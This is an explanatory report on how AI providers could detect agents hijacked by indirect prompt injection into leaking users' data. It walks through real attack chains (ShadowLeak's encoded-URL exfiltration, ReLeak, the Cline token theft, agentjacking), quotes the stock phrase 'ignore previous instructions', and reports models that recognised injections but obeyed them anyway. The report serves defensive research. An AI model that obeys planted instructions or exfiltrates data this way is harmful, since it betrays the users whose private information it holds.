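# Provider-side telemetry for detecting AI agents hijacked into exfiltrating data

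## How an agent is hijacked and what its provider can see

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page, running a command or sending a message. Many people and companies now let agents work inside their email and files. An agent with that access can also send private data to a stranger. An attacker can make it do so by putting instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and doesn't need to break into anything.

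An agent's provider, the company that serves the model or hosts the agent, keeps records of the work agents do for its many customers. This telemetry ranges from metadata (times, tool names, data sizes, destinations) to the full text of everything the agent read and wrote. Detection at the provider means searching these records for agents that have begun to act for someone other than their user. The problem resembles payment-card fraud and insider threat, the misuse of access by an organisation's own staff, because both involve valid credentials used for a purpose their owner did not choose. A hijacked agent likewise uses permissions its user granted, so it passes every identity check and only its behaviour can reveal the hijacking.

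### Agents, sessions and traces

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it a list of tools, which the model uses by writing tool calls. Each tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the search words for a mailbox or the address of a web page. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which the agent receives a user's prompt, then alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs until it makes no further tool calls. A session is one run of an agent on a user's task, from the request to the last action. The trace of a session is the recorded sequence of its tool calls, with their arguments and results.

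Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email. An invented trace of that session, with one call that does not belong there, might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search mail | Messages received today | A list of 14 messages |
| 2 | Read message | Message 3, from the personnel department | A new employee's name and home address |
| 3 | Read message | Message 9, from an outside sender | Ordinary business text, plus hidden instructions for an assistant |
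| 4 | Open web page | An address the user never mentioned, ending in a long coded string | A short page of no interest |

The user then receives a good summary and notices nothing. A provider that kept only metadata would know the times, the tool names, the size of each result and the domain the agent opened in step 4. With the full trace, an investigator could also see that the address opened in step 4 came from message 9 and that the coded string contains the name and address from message 3. The user's request is not strictly part of the trace, but an investigator needs it to judge step 4 because some users do ask their agents to send things to outside addresses.

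### From planted text to outbound data

The attack in this example is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, to redirect the agent to the attacker's goal. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the three parties to an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The paper credits Greshake and colleagues with demonstrating the threat in 2023.

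Hijacking works because developers combine their own instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return into a single stretch of natural language as the model's input. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that applications have no reliable mechanism for keeping instructions apart from data within that text. A sentence in an email that reads like an order may have the effect of one. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, a document or a database record.

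Hijackings usually follow the same sequence. An attacker plants the text, and a user who is unaware of it later asks the agent for something ordinary. The agent calls a tool to fetch material for the task, the tool's result includes the planted text, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. The agent then collects private data with tools it already has and sends the data to the attacker with another tool, or sometimes the same one. Sending data to a party that its owner did not authorise to have it is called exfiltration. *AgentSys* (2026) adds that one attacker can plant text in many pages or documents and so compromise many agents without interacting with any of them. This is one reason a company that handles many customers' sessions might notice an attack that no single customer could.

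Data can leave by several routes. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December 2026, describes three such attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to work email, chats and files. The attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not need to open it. When the victim later made a normal request, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and the data went out through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attackers who used them.

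### ShadowLeak

Researchers at the security company Radware documented one such attack from first attempt to final success, and it is the clearest case of a leak that only the provider could see. They targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. It reads web pages and documents for five to thirty minutes before delivering a report, and users can connect it to Gmail.

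Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, describes an attack designed to steal a name and address from a personnel email in a victim's inbox. The researchers sent the same inbox a second email that looked like ordinary business correspondence, but whose underlying code could hide instructions for the agent in tiny or white-on-white type. The user then asked the agent to research the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both emails, took the name and address from the genuine one, and opened a web page on the attacker's server with both values included in the URL. The request itself delivered the data, because whoever runs a web server can read every URL requested from it. At first the agent would not put raw personal data in a URL, but it included the data in encoded form once the planted text presented encoding as a security measure. Because the model did the encoding, the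 software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. *ShadowLeak* reports that this version succeeded in every repeated test.

Earlier attacks, such as EchoLeak, leaked data through the user's own application, which fetched an image from an address the attacker had supplied. A web gateway or a program on the laptop had some chance of catching that request because it started on the customer's side. In ShadowLeak, the browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, and neither the request nor the stolen data passed through the customer's network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory of 18 September, concludes that the affected organisation has no clear traces to monitor and no forensic evidence at its boundary. That is slightly too strong if one counts the planted email, which would still be in the mailbox but could prove only that someone had attempted the attack.

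Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* adds Radware's confirmation that the attack no longer works, along with its view that a large part of the threat remains undiscovered. None of these accounts reports a real victim. The following records, if the company hosting the agent kept them, would have shown the leak:

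- the user's request, which asked for research on emails and named no outside address;
- the text of the planted email, as the mail tool returned it, including the parts invisible to a human reader;
- the call to the browsing tool, with its time and the full address, on a domain that appeared in the planted email and nowhere in the request;
- the coded string in that address, which decodes to a name and address that the agent had read shortly before;
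- repeated calls to the same address after failures, since the planted text told the agent to keep trying;
- the outbound connection in the network logs of OpenAI's own servers.

Few of these records are suspicious on their own. Deep Research is designed to open unfamiliar sites, and many harmless web addresses end in long coded strings. Together, however, the records show that a value from a private message was sent to an address supplied by an outsider's email, although the user had asked for nothing of the kind. Radware therefore recommends continuous monitoring that compares an agent's actions with its user's original goal. The company had a commercial interest in this advice because it was also inviting customers to try an agent-protection product, but the advice does fit a case where the evidence lay in the connections between records. How much of that evidence a provider may collect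 and keep depends on privacy law and its contracts.

### Planted, resisted, obeyed

An agent can encounter an injection without being hijacked. In December 2026 a developer found that error messages from the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud company, contained instructions for AI agents to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the agent's task and the instructions it was operating under. Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice, called it a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) found no evidence that any agent had returned the data. Many of the injections that researchers find on the open web also have not been shown to hijack an agent. These include hidden text that the security firm Zscaler found on websites, meant to steer agents into making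 cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

In Radware's failed attempts, the agent resisted the injection. A plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address failed because the agent recognised it as malicious. In other runs, the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. A provider would find planted text in those traces, and perhaps an odd web search, but no hijack.

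In some of Radware's runs, the agent called the attacker's address but left out the personal data. Under the definition most useful for detection, this is a hijacked session even without exfiltration, because the agent acted on an injected instruction. A provider has good reason to want an alert for it, since the next attempt may well include the data.

How often injections succeed depends heavily on the attacker. Radware's advisory reports that a simple instruction with a plain address succeeded roughly half the time and the refined version every time, but it does not give the number of runs for either. *A Systematic Survey* cites success rates above 60% on two research benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and of 50 to 80% against production coding agents. Both benchmarks predate the current generation of models. More importantly, all these figures come from attacks that researchers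 designed and aimed, so they do not measure the share of real planted texts that work, let alone the share of all sessions that are hijacked.

### Misuse and accident

Users sometimes steal data with agents that nobody has hijacked. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator who used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, compromised 27 organisations and stole more than 600,000 card records. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) presents another such case, which Spain's data protection agency is investigating, in which an attacker's agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Because these agents did what their operators wanted, the provider should act against the account, whereas the account holder in a hijacking is the victim and needs a warning.

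Other leaks have no attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine review, read through the computer's stored variables instead, and exposed live passwords. The outbound data might look much the same as in a hijacking, so an investigator has to find where the action originated. Misuse originates in the user's request, a hijacking in something the agent read, and an accident in neither.

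That test can fail when an attacker fakes the user's request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports on research by Manifold Security into Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Because the assistant never checked whether a click was real, another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks and make the assistant read the user's Gmail or calendar. To the provider, such a session appears to begin with a genuine request, and the trace may contain no planted text.

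### Three vantage points

In ShadowLeak, OpenAI both served the model and hosted the agent. These roles are often split. A software firm may build an agent on another company's model, or a coding agent may run on a developer's laptop while the model runs in the cloud. Each party's view depends on which part of the loop runs on its machines.

| | Company serving only the model | Company hosting the whole agent | Customer's own security team |
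|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes, in the form the agent's software passes on | Yes | Sometimes, from its own devices or from logs the host supplies |
| Content the agent read | Yes, whatever returns to the model's input | Yes | Holds the mailbox and files, but may not know which items the agent read |
| Tool arguments | Yes, as the model wrote them | Yes, as written and as carried out | Only if the agent runs on its machines or the host supplies logs |
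| Network destination | Only where it appears in the arguments | Yes, for tools that run on its servers | Yes for an agent on its own network, no for one in the host's cloud |
| Other customers' sessions | Yes, across the products built on its model | Yes, for its own product | No |

The host has the most complete view of any one session, and the company serving the model may have the widest view across sessions. The customer's team has an advantage that the table does not show. It knows its own business, so it can tell at once whether an unfamiliar domain belongs to a new supplier.

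In a June 2026 demonstration involving an agent that ran on the customer's side, Tenet Security planted instructions in error reports held by Sentry, a service that developers use to track software faults. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the planted report and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet put its success rate at 85% across popular agents and confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets. The model's provider receives the planted report as a tool result, and its model writes the command. Any connection to the attacker, though, leaves from the developer's computer, where the customer's security software could observe it but the provider could not. In Tenet's account, that software had nothing recognisably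 malicious to detect.

### A real theft in 2026

Most of the cases so far are researchers' demonstrations, but the theft of a publishing credential from Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, was not an authorised test.

In December 2025 Cline set up an automatic job on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which Anthropic's Claude analysed each incoming issue (a bug report or request) and could run commands. Any GitHub user could put instructions in front of Claude by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the job within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which remained available for about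 eight hours. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that the altered package only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, and that the intruder took no user data.

Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the intrusion to an unknown actor. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched public archives of GitHub activity and found that another account had opened an issue with planted instructions on 28 January, using a method apparently copied from Khan's test copy. Bargury thought the person behind it was a bug hunter who probably meant to prove a point, because the payload was harmless and the same account had made attempts on another company's repository the day before. Whatever the motive, a token was stolen, but the link between the theft and the 28 January issue is Bargury's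 reconstruction. Cline's own account explains how an attacker could have used such an issue to steal the token, but does not identify who did it.

If the reconstruction is right, the case shows that data theft caused by a hijacked agent may not appear in the agent's trace. Claude's session would have contained an issue with a strange title and a command to install software from an unfamiliar source. The installed code tampered with a storage cache that Cline's nightly release job also used, and the secrets, including the token, leaked later from that job. A detector that only checked the agent's own tool calls for private data would have found none, but flagging the installation command could have given Cline twenty days' warning before anyone used the token.

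### How to count a detector's errors

Any such detector will miss some hijacked sessions and flag some innocent ones, and three measures describe how well it does. Recall is the share of hijacked sessions that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really are hijacked. Take an invented test on 1,000 sessions:

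| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is 80 out of 125, or 64%, so about two in three alerts are real hijacks. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, but precision uses both, so it also depends on how common hijacks are. Where hijacks are rare, the same detector would produce mostly false alarms.

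The figures also depend on what the testers count as hijacked. Under the definition used here, a session in which the agent read planted text and ignored it counts as innocent. A detector that reacts to the planted text will flag many such sessions, which raises its false-positive rate, although a provider might want to know that someone is planting instructions in its customers' mail. Testers who counted those sessions as hijacked would report much better results from the same alerts.

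## How rare hijacked sessions are and what that does to alerts

In the invented test of 1,000 sessions, one session in ten was hijacked. The share in live traffic is almost certainly far smaller, and a short formula shows how much this lowers precision.

### From prevalence to precision

Precision depends on three quantities: the prevalence of hijacked sessions (π), the detector's recall (R) and its false-positive rate (F). Suppose a provider handles N sessions. Of these, Nπ are hijacked, and the detector flags NπR of them. The other N(1 − π) sessions are innocent, and the detector flags N(1 − π)F of those by mistake. Dividing the hijacked sessions flagged by all the sessions flagged cancels N and leaves:

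precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With the figures from the invented test (π = 0.1, R = 0.8, F = 0.05), this gives 0.08 / 0.125, or 64%, the same answer as counting.

If a provider handles 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is hijacked, it has 100 hijacked sessions a day. Suppose its detector also has a recall of 80%, but a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, fifty times lower than in the test. The detector would flag 80 of the hijacked sessions and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. Its precision would be 80 / 10,080, or 0.8%, so a reviewer would open 125 innocent sessions for every hijacked one. On a test set in which half the sessions were attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%.

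Even if the detector caught all 100 hijacks, precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 7.4% but still leave 1,000 false alerts a day. For half of all alerts to be real, false alerts would have to fall to 80 a day to match the 80 true ones, which requires a false-positive rate of about 8 in a million. For nine in ten alerts to be real, the rate would have to be below 1 in a million.

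An alert with a precision of 0.8% is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given session was hijacked from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 126. The increase is a factor of about 800, roughly R / F. At those odds, a provider might reasonably ask a user to confirm an action, but it could hardly pay someone to read every flagged session.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

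Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, producing a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66%. With a recall of 70%, precision would fall only to about 58%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, however, it would drop to about 2% even if recall were perfect. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that it would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Several of the detectors with test results at the time missed that target by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

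Axelsson acknowledged that the two intrusions a day were an assumption. The paper also had to assume how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, because nobody had run the experiment with them. Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, and judged that most would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. If that is right, even a false-positive rate of 8 in a million would be too high for the provider in the example.

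In the 10-million-session example, the detector misses 20 hijacks among almost 10 million unflagged sessions, so an unflagged session has a 2-in-a-million chance of being hijacked. That chance is low mainly because hijacks are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% of sessions correctly, so accuracy is useless for judging a detector when hijacks are this rare.

### An estimate from the open web

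The prevalence of 1 in 100,000 is also invented, and no provider appears to have published the real figure for its own sessions. If that prevalence were correct, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hijack. A provider could instead estimate the number of hijacks by dividing its confirmed alerts by its detector's recall, but it knows that recall only for attacks that testers devised, and real attackers may use different ones.

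Outsiders can at least estimate how often an agent would come across planted text on the public web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a search of 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then grouped near-identical matches for two people to review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

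They also tested how often models obey such text. They took 100 different injections from the collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats, for 5,200 trials in all. Compliance depended heavily on the format:

| What the model received | Share of trials in which it obeyed |
|---|---|
| The raw server response, including technical headers | 0.2% |
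| The page's HTML code | 1.1% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% |
| Plain text with the code stripped out | 3.9% |
| Plain text, small models only | 8.0% |

Code and layout often show that a sentence is hidden from human readers, and plain text removes that clue. But the 0.2% for raw responses makes the models look better than it should, because more than a quarter of those trials ended in an error, often caused by a page too long for the model.

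These numbers give a rough estimate of the prevalence, π. If a session reads n random pages, a share q of all pages contains an injection, and the agent obeys a share s of the injections it reads, then π is approximately n × q × s. A session that reads 20 pages has about a 1-in-6,200 chance of meeting an injection, so π is about 3 in 10 million if s is 0.2% and about 13 in a million if s is 8%. For a provider with 10 million sessions a day, that is between 3 and 130 hijacks a day. Closed-source models, the category that includes OpenAI's GPT models, obeyed in 0.6% of trials across all formats, which would mean about ten hijacks a day.

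The example's invented rate of 1 in 100,000 is therefore near the top of this range. At the bottom of the range, the same detector would produce two or three true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day.

Detecting planted text isn't enough to find hijacked sessions. On the same figures, a detector that recognised every injection and never mistook anything else for one would flag about 1,600 sessions a day, but the agent would have obeyed the injection in only 3 to 130 of them. The detector's precision at finding hijacks would therefore equal the compliance rate, between 0.2% and 8%. A warning from the model doesn't show that it resisted the injection, either. Closed-source models pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials, but the researchers found six cases in which a model recognised an injection and obeyed it anyway.

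### Reasons the true figure may be lower

Most of the injections in the study are not meant to steal data. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and many others are meant to stop companies from copying a site's content or to promote a product. An agent that obeys one of these has been hijacked in the strict sense, but the harm to its user is little more than a bad answer.

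Only ten pages held injections meant to extract data, and that count includes pages the researchers found through two additional search services, Censys and Shodan. On six of the ten, the target was the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), not anything belonging to the user. Even if all ten had come from the 1.2 billion URLs, the chance of an agent obeying one during a 20-page session would be at most about 1 in 75 million. The provider with 10 million sessions a day would then have one such case a week at the highest compliance rate and roughly one every ten months at the lowest.

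On more than half of the affected pages, the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a web server sends along with a page. A browsing tool that gives the model only the page's text leaves these out. Injections were also less common on the 10,000 most popular domains, where agents presumably do much of their reading. The 9,676 affected pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, individual sites), so an agent that reads one may well read several in the same session. This concentrates the injections in fewer sessions than the calculation assumes.

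### Reasons it may be higher

The most dangerous attacks do not appear in web archives. The ShadowLeak email, for example, was in a private mailbox, so a search of Common Crawl could not have found it. An attacker who writes for a particular agent and tests the text first can also expect a success rate far above 8%, as Radware's final version showed.

Even for the public web, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* presents its count as a lower bound. The search could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or in images. It could not reach pages behind a login, or pages that a site serves only to AI agents while showing ordinary visitors something harmless. The summarising task is another source of error, in either direction, because the researchers did not measure whether a model that obeyed would also use its tools for the attacker.

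Exposure also depends on which sites people send agents to. The study found raised injection rates on job listings and shopping sites, even among some popular domains, and people have good reasons to use agents there. Exposure increases with session length too, so a research task that reads 200 pages has ten times the exposure of one that reads 20.

Prevalence can also jump from one day to the next. If an attacker emails 100,000 users of a mail assistant, a tenth of them ask for a summary that day, and 2% of the attacks succeed, the attacker hijacks 200 sessions. That is more than the highest estimate for the entire open web. A provider might have a month with hardly any hijacks and then a day like this one, and an average over both would be too high for the month and too low for the day.

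### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published on 23 April 2026, describes a three-stage search of the same archive, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and then reviewed the results by hand.

They needed the later stages because most of the matches from a simple phrase search were harmless. Many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* similarly found that only 43% of its Common Crawl matches were real injections. An agent provider would have the same problem, since a session in which someone asks for a summary of a security article is a hard negative, meaning an innocent session that looks like an attack. The same customers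 are also likely to produce such sessions repeatedly. Erbacher and colleagues, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, return to Axelsson's argument and recommend that researchers analyse false positives as closely as true ones. A provider that did this could learn to recognise one kind of innocent session and remove a whole group of false alerts at once.

Google found few attempts to steal data, and most were crude. It saw little sign that attackers were using the exfiltration prompts security researchers published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns either. However, Forcepoint thought identical templates on several domains suggested organised tools.

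Google found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so nobody can convert the increase into a rate per page or per session. If the same growth continued, malicious injections would roughly triple in a year, which is still small compared with the fortyfold gap between the lowest and highest estimates of prevalence. Google's figure also excludes pages and mailboxes that Common Crawl does not cover.

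### Success rates in system cards

AI companies publish much more about how often attacks succeed than about how often they occur. The success rates usually appear in a system card, which describes the tests a company ran on a new model.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score that OpenAI released on 7 October. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% succeeded.

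These rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives a single-attempt success rate of 0.1% on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6.

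A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If the 129 browser scenarios were independent trials, a true attack success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also adapt, and a model may resist the attacks in one test but not those in another. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor believes no other benchmark had broken. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but the successful attacks are still evidence that these models are vulnerable.

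These percentages measure how often attacks succeed, not how common hijacked sessions are. Every trial in a system card contains an attack, whereas almost no ordinary session does. To estimate prevalence, a provider would have to multiply the success rate by the share of its sessions that encounter an attack. With a success rate of 2%, prevalence would be 2 in 100,000 if one session in a thousand encountered an attack, and 2 in 100 million if one in a million did.

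The two numbers must also refer to the same kind of attack. Multiplying professional testers' success rate by the number of crude injections on the web would probably give too high a result. The success rate must also match the number of attempts an attacker gets. Success after 15 attempts is relevant to an attacker who can send 15 emails, but a web page that an agent visits once gets one try. A single-attempt rate can't be reliably converted into a rate for many attempts, or the reverse. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly all attacks would have succeeded well before the 200th attempt, but more than a fifth still hadn't succeeded after 200.

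Models that are harder to hijack protect users, but they also make the provider's alerts less reliable. If attacks on the model in the 10-million-session example succeeded a tenth as often, there would be 10 hijacked sessions a day instead of 100. The detector would flag 8 of them along with the same 10,000 innocent sessions, so precision would fall from 0.8% to 0.08%.

### Calls, sessions, accounts and campaigns

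A detector could judge each tool call, account, or campaign instead of each session. A campaign here is all the sessions that one attacker's planted text reaches. Axelsson faced the same choice when treating ten log records as one event, and left open how much data a system should examine before we can say it missed an intrusion.

The choice has a large effect on the workload. Suppose that each of the 10 million sessions contains 20 tool calls, each hijacked session contains two malicious calls, and each account runs ten sessions a day. Suppose also that four campaigns, each sending data to its own domain, caused the 100 hijacks, and that the provider looks for these campaigns by judging each of the 200,000 outside domains its agents contact. The table applies a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% to every unit.

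| Unit judged | Units a day | Malicious units | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 200 million | 200 | 160 | 200,000 | 0.08% |
| Session | 10 million | 100 | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Account | 1 million | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Outside domain | 200,000 | 4 | About 3 | 200 | 1.6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 0.1% false-positive rate in all four cases, even though one would produce a thousand times as many false alerts as another. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs to know what each one counts.

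An innocent session with 20 calls gives a call-level detector 20 chances to make a mistake, so a provider can't improve its results just by grouping alerts into larger units, such as sessions. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent calls and its mistakes are independent, about 2% of these sessions would contain at least one false alert. To keep the session-level rate at 0.1%, the rate per call would have to be about 0.005%.

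Flagging accounts instead of sessions has the same problem. If the provider flags an account whenever any of its ten sessions raises an alert, almost 1% of innocent accounts will be flagged on a given day, and precision returns to about 0.8%. Grouping by account helps when the false alerts come repeatedly from the same customers, such as a security firm whose staff regularly read about prompt injection. If 1,000 accounts produced all 10,000 false alerts, a reviewer could review each account once, and precision would be the 7.4% in the table.

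Campaigns mainly reduce the recall a detector needs. In the example, each campaign hijacks 25 sessions, and the provider may need to catch only one of them to discover the attacker's domain. A detector that recognised only 10% of hijacked sessions would have a 93% chance of flagging at least one of the 25 if its misses were independent. They may not be, because the same planted text can exploit the same blind spot every time. Still, a provider that expects large campaigns can set a much stricter threshold, which gives far fewer false alarms but misses most individual hijacks. This doesn't protect the target of a single, carefully written email, because the detector has only one session to catch.

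## Scoring each action as card issuers score each payment

Banks also search for a few bad events among millions of innocent ones, and researchers have published figures on how well banks do it. An agent provider could treat each outgoing action, such as a web request or an email, as a bank treats a payment. It would score each action by comparing it with the account's history, then send the highest-scoring actions to a reviewer.

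### From the terminal to the investigator

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one in daily use at a payments company. Each payment passes through five layers. First, the terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status and the available balance. Blocking rules then refuse payments that are clearly fraudulent, such as an internet purchase from an unsecured site. Investigators write these rules by hand and keep them simple and precise, because each one can stop a payment.

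The company authorises payments that get through but continues to examine them. Software adds features that compare each payment with the cardholder's profile, such as average spending, purchases per day and the location of the last purchase. Handwritten rules use these features to score the payment. One rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A supervised statistical model, trained on past payments labelled fraudulent or genuine, then estimates the probability of fraud from all the features together. A common choice is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify the payment through a series of simple tests and then vote on the result.

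Investigators, the fifth layer, call the cardholders behind the riskiest payments, label each payment and block any card that a thief has used. The company usually retrains the model on these labels overnight.

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, put the time limit for a check during payment at about a hundred milliseconds, so banks run their more accurate models afterwards. A user waiting several minutes for an agent's report would hardly notice an extra second, so a provider could run its more accurate model before the action takes effect. The provider also has more reason than a bank to check first, because nobody can retrieve leaked data the way a bank can refund a stolen payment.

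### Profile and velocity features

A payment's own details reveal little, since thieves and cardholders shop in many of the same places. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, explain that most researchers therefore measure how recently, how often and how much a card has spent. The simplest such feature is the time since the card's previous payment:

gap(t) = time of payment t − time of payment t − 1

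Short gaps are suspicious because thieves tend to use a stolen card several times in quick succession. A second formula adds up recent spending of the same kind:

spend(t) = sum of the card's payments in the 24 hours before t, in the same country as t

Counting the payments in a recent window, instead of adding their amounts, gives a frequency. Fraud teams call both the counts and the sums velocity features. Nguyen and colleagues tested 13 such features on a dataset of over 30 million payments. Adding them raised a random forest's area under the precision-recall curve (roughly its average precision across all levels of recall) from 0.163 to 0.219.

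Three similar features would suit an agent's outgoing calls:

first(t) = 1 if the account has never contacted the destination of call t, otherwise 0

volume(t) = bytes sent in call t / median bytes the account sends in a call with that tool

delay(t) = time of call t − time the agent last received outside content

The first replaces a count of visits to a merchant, the second compares an amount with usual spending, and the third measures the gap between two different kinds of event. A content-blind detector, which uses only metadata, could calculate all three as long as the metadata shows which tool results came from outside.

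However, an account's history is a less reliable baseline than a card's. One business account may cover thousands of people, and the median of their habits describes none of them. A new account has no history, so every destination looks new. Research agents open unfamiliar sites all day, so a first visit is almost no evidence of hijacking.

Velocity features also work best when theft takes several steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that over 90% of defrauded cards had another payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three more. ShadowLeak, by contrast, needed only one successful web request. Some attacks do leave earlier signs. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) notes that thieves may test a stolen card with one or two payments before attempting larger ones.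 A provider that counted calls to new domains would see much the same pattern in Radware's unsuccessful runs, in which the agent contacted the attacker's address without including the data.

### One session scored by hand

Take again the invented session in which a user asks for a summary of the day's email and the agent opens an address the user never mentioned. Suppose the agent received the outside email at 09:00:12 and opened the address at 09:00:20. The account had never contacted that domain, and the request carried 640 bytes against a median of 80. The provider now needs to know how common such values are in hijacked and innocent sessions. The percentages here are invented too:

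| Feature | Value | Share of hijacked sessions | Share of innocent sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with destination | Yes | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Bytes against the median | 8 times | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Delay after outside content | 8 seconds | 80% | 20% | 4 |

If the features were independent, the provider could multiply the ratios to get 480. With a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the session would then have about a 1-in-210 chance of being hijacked.

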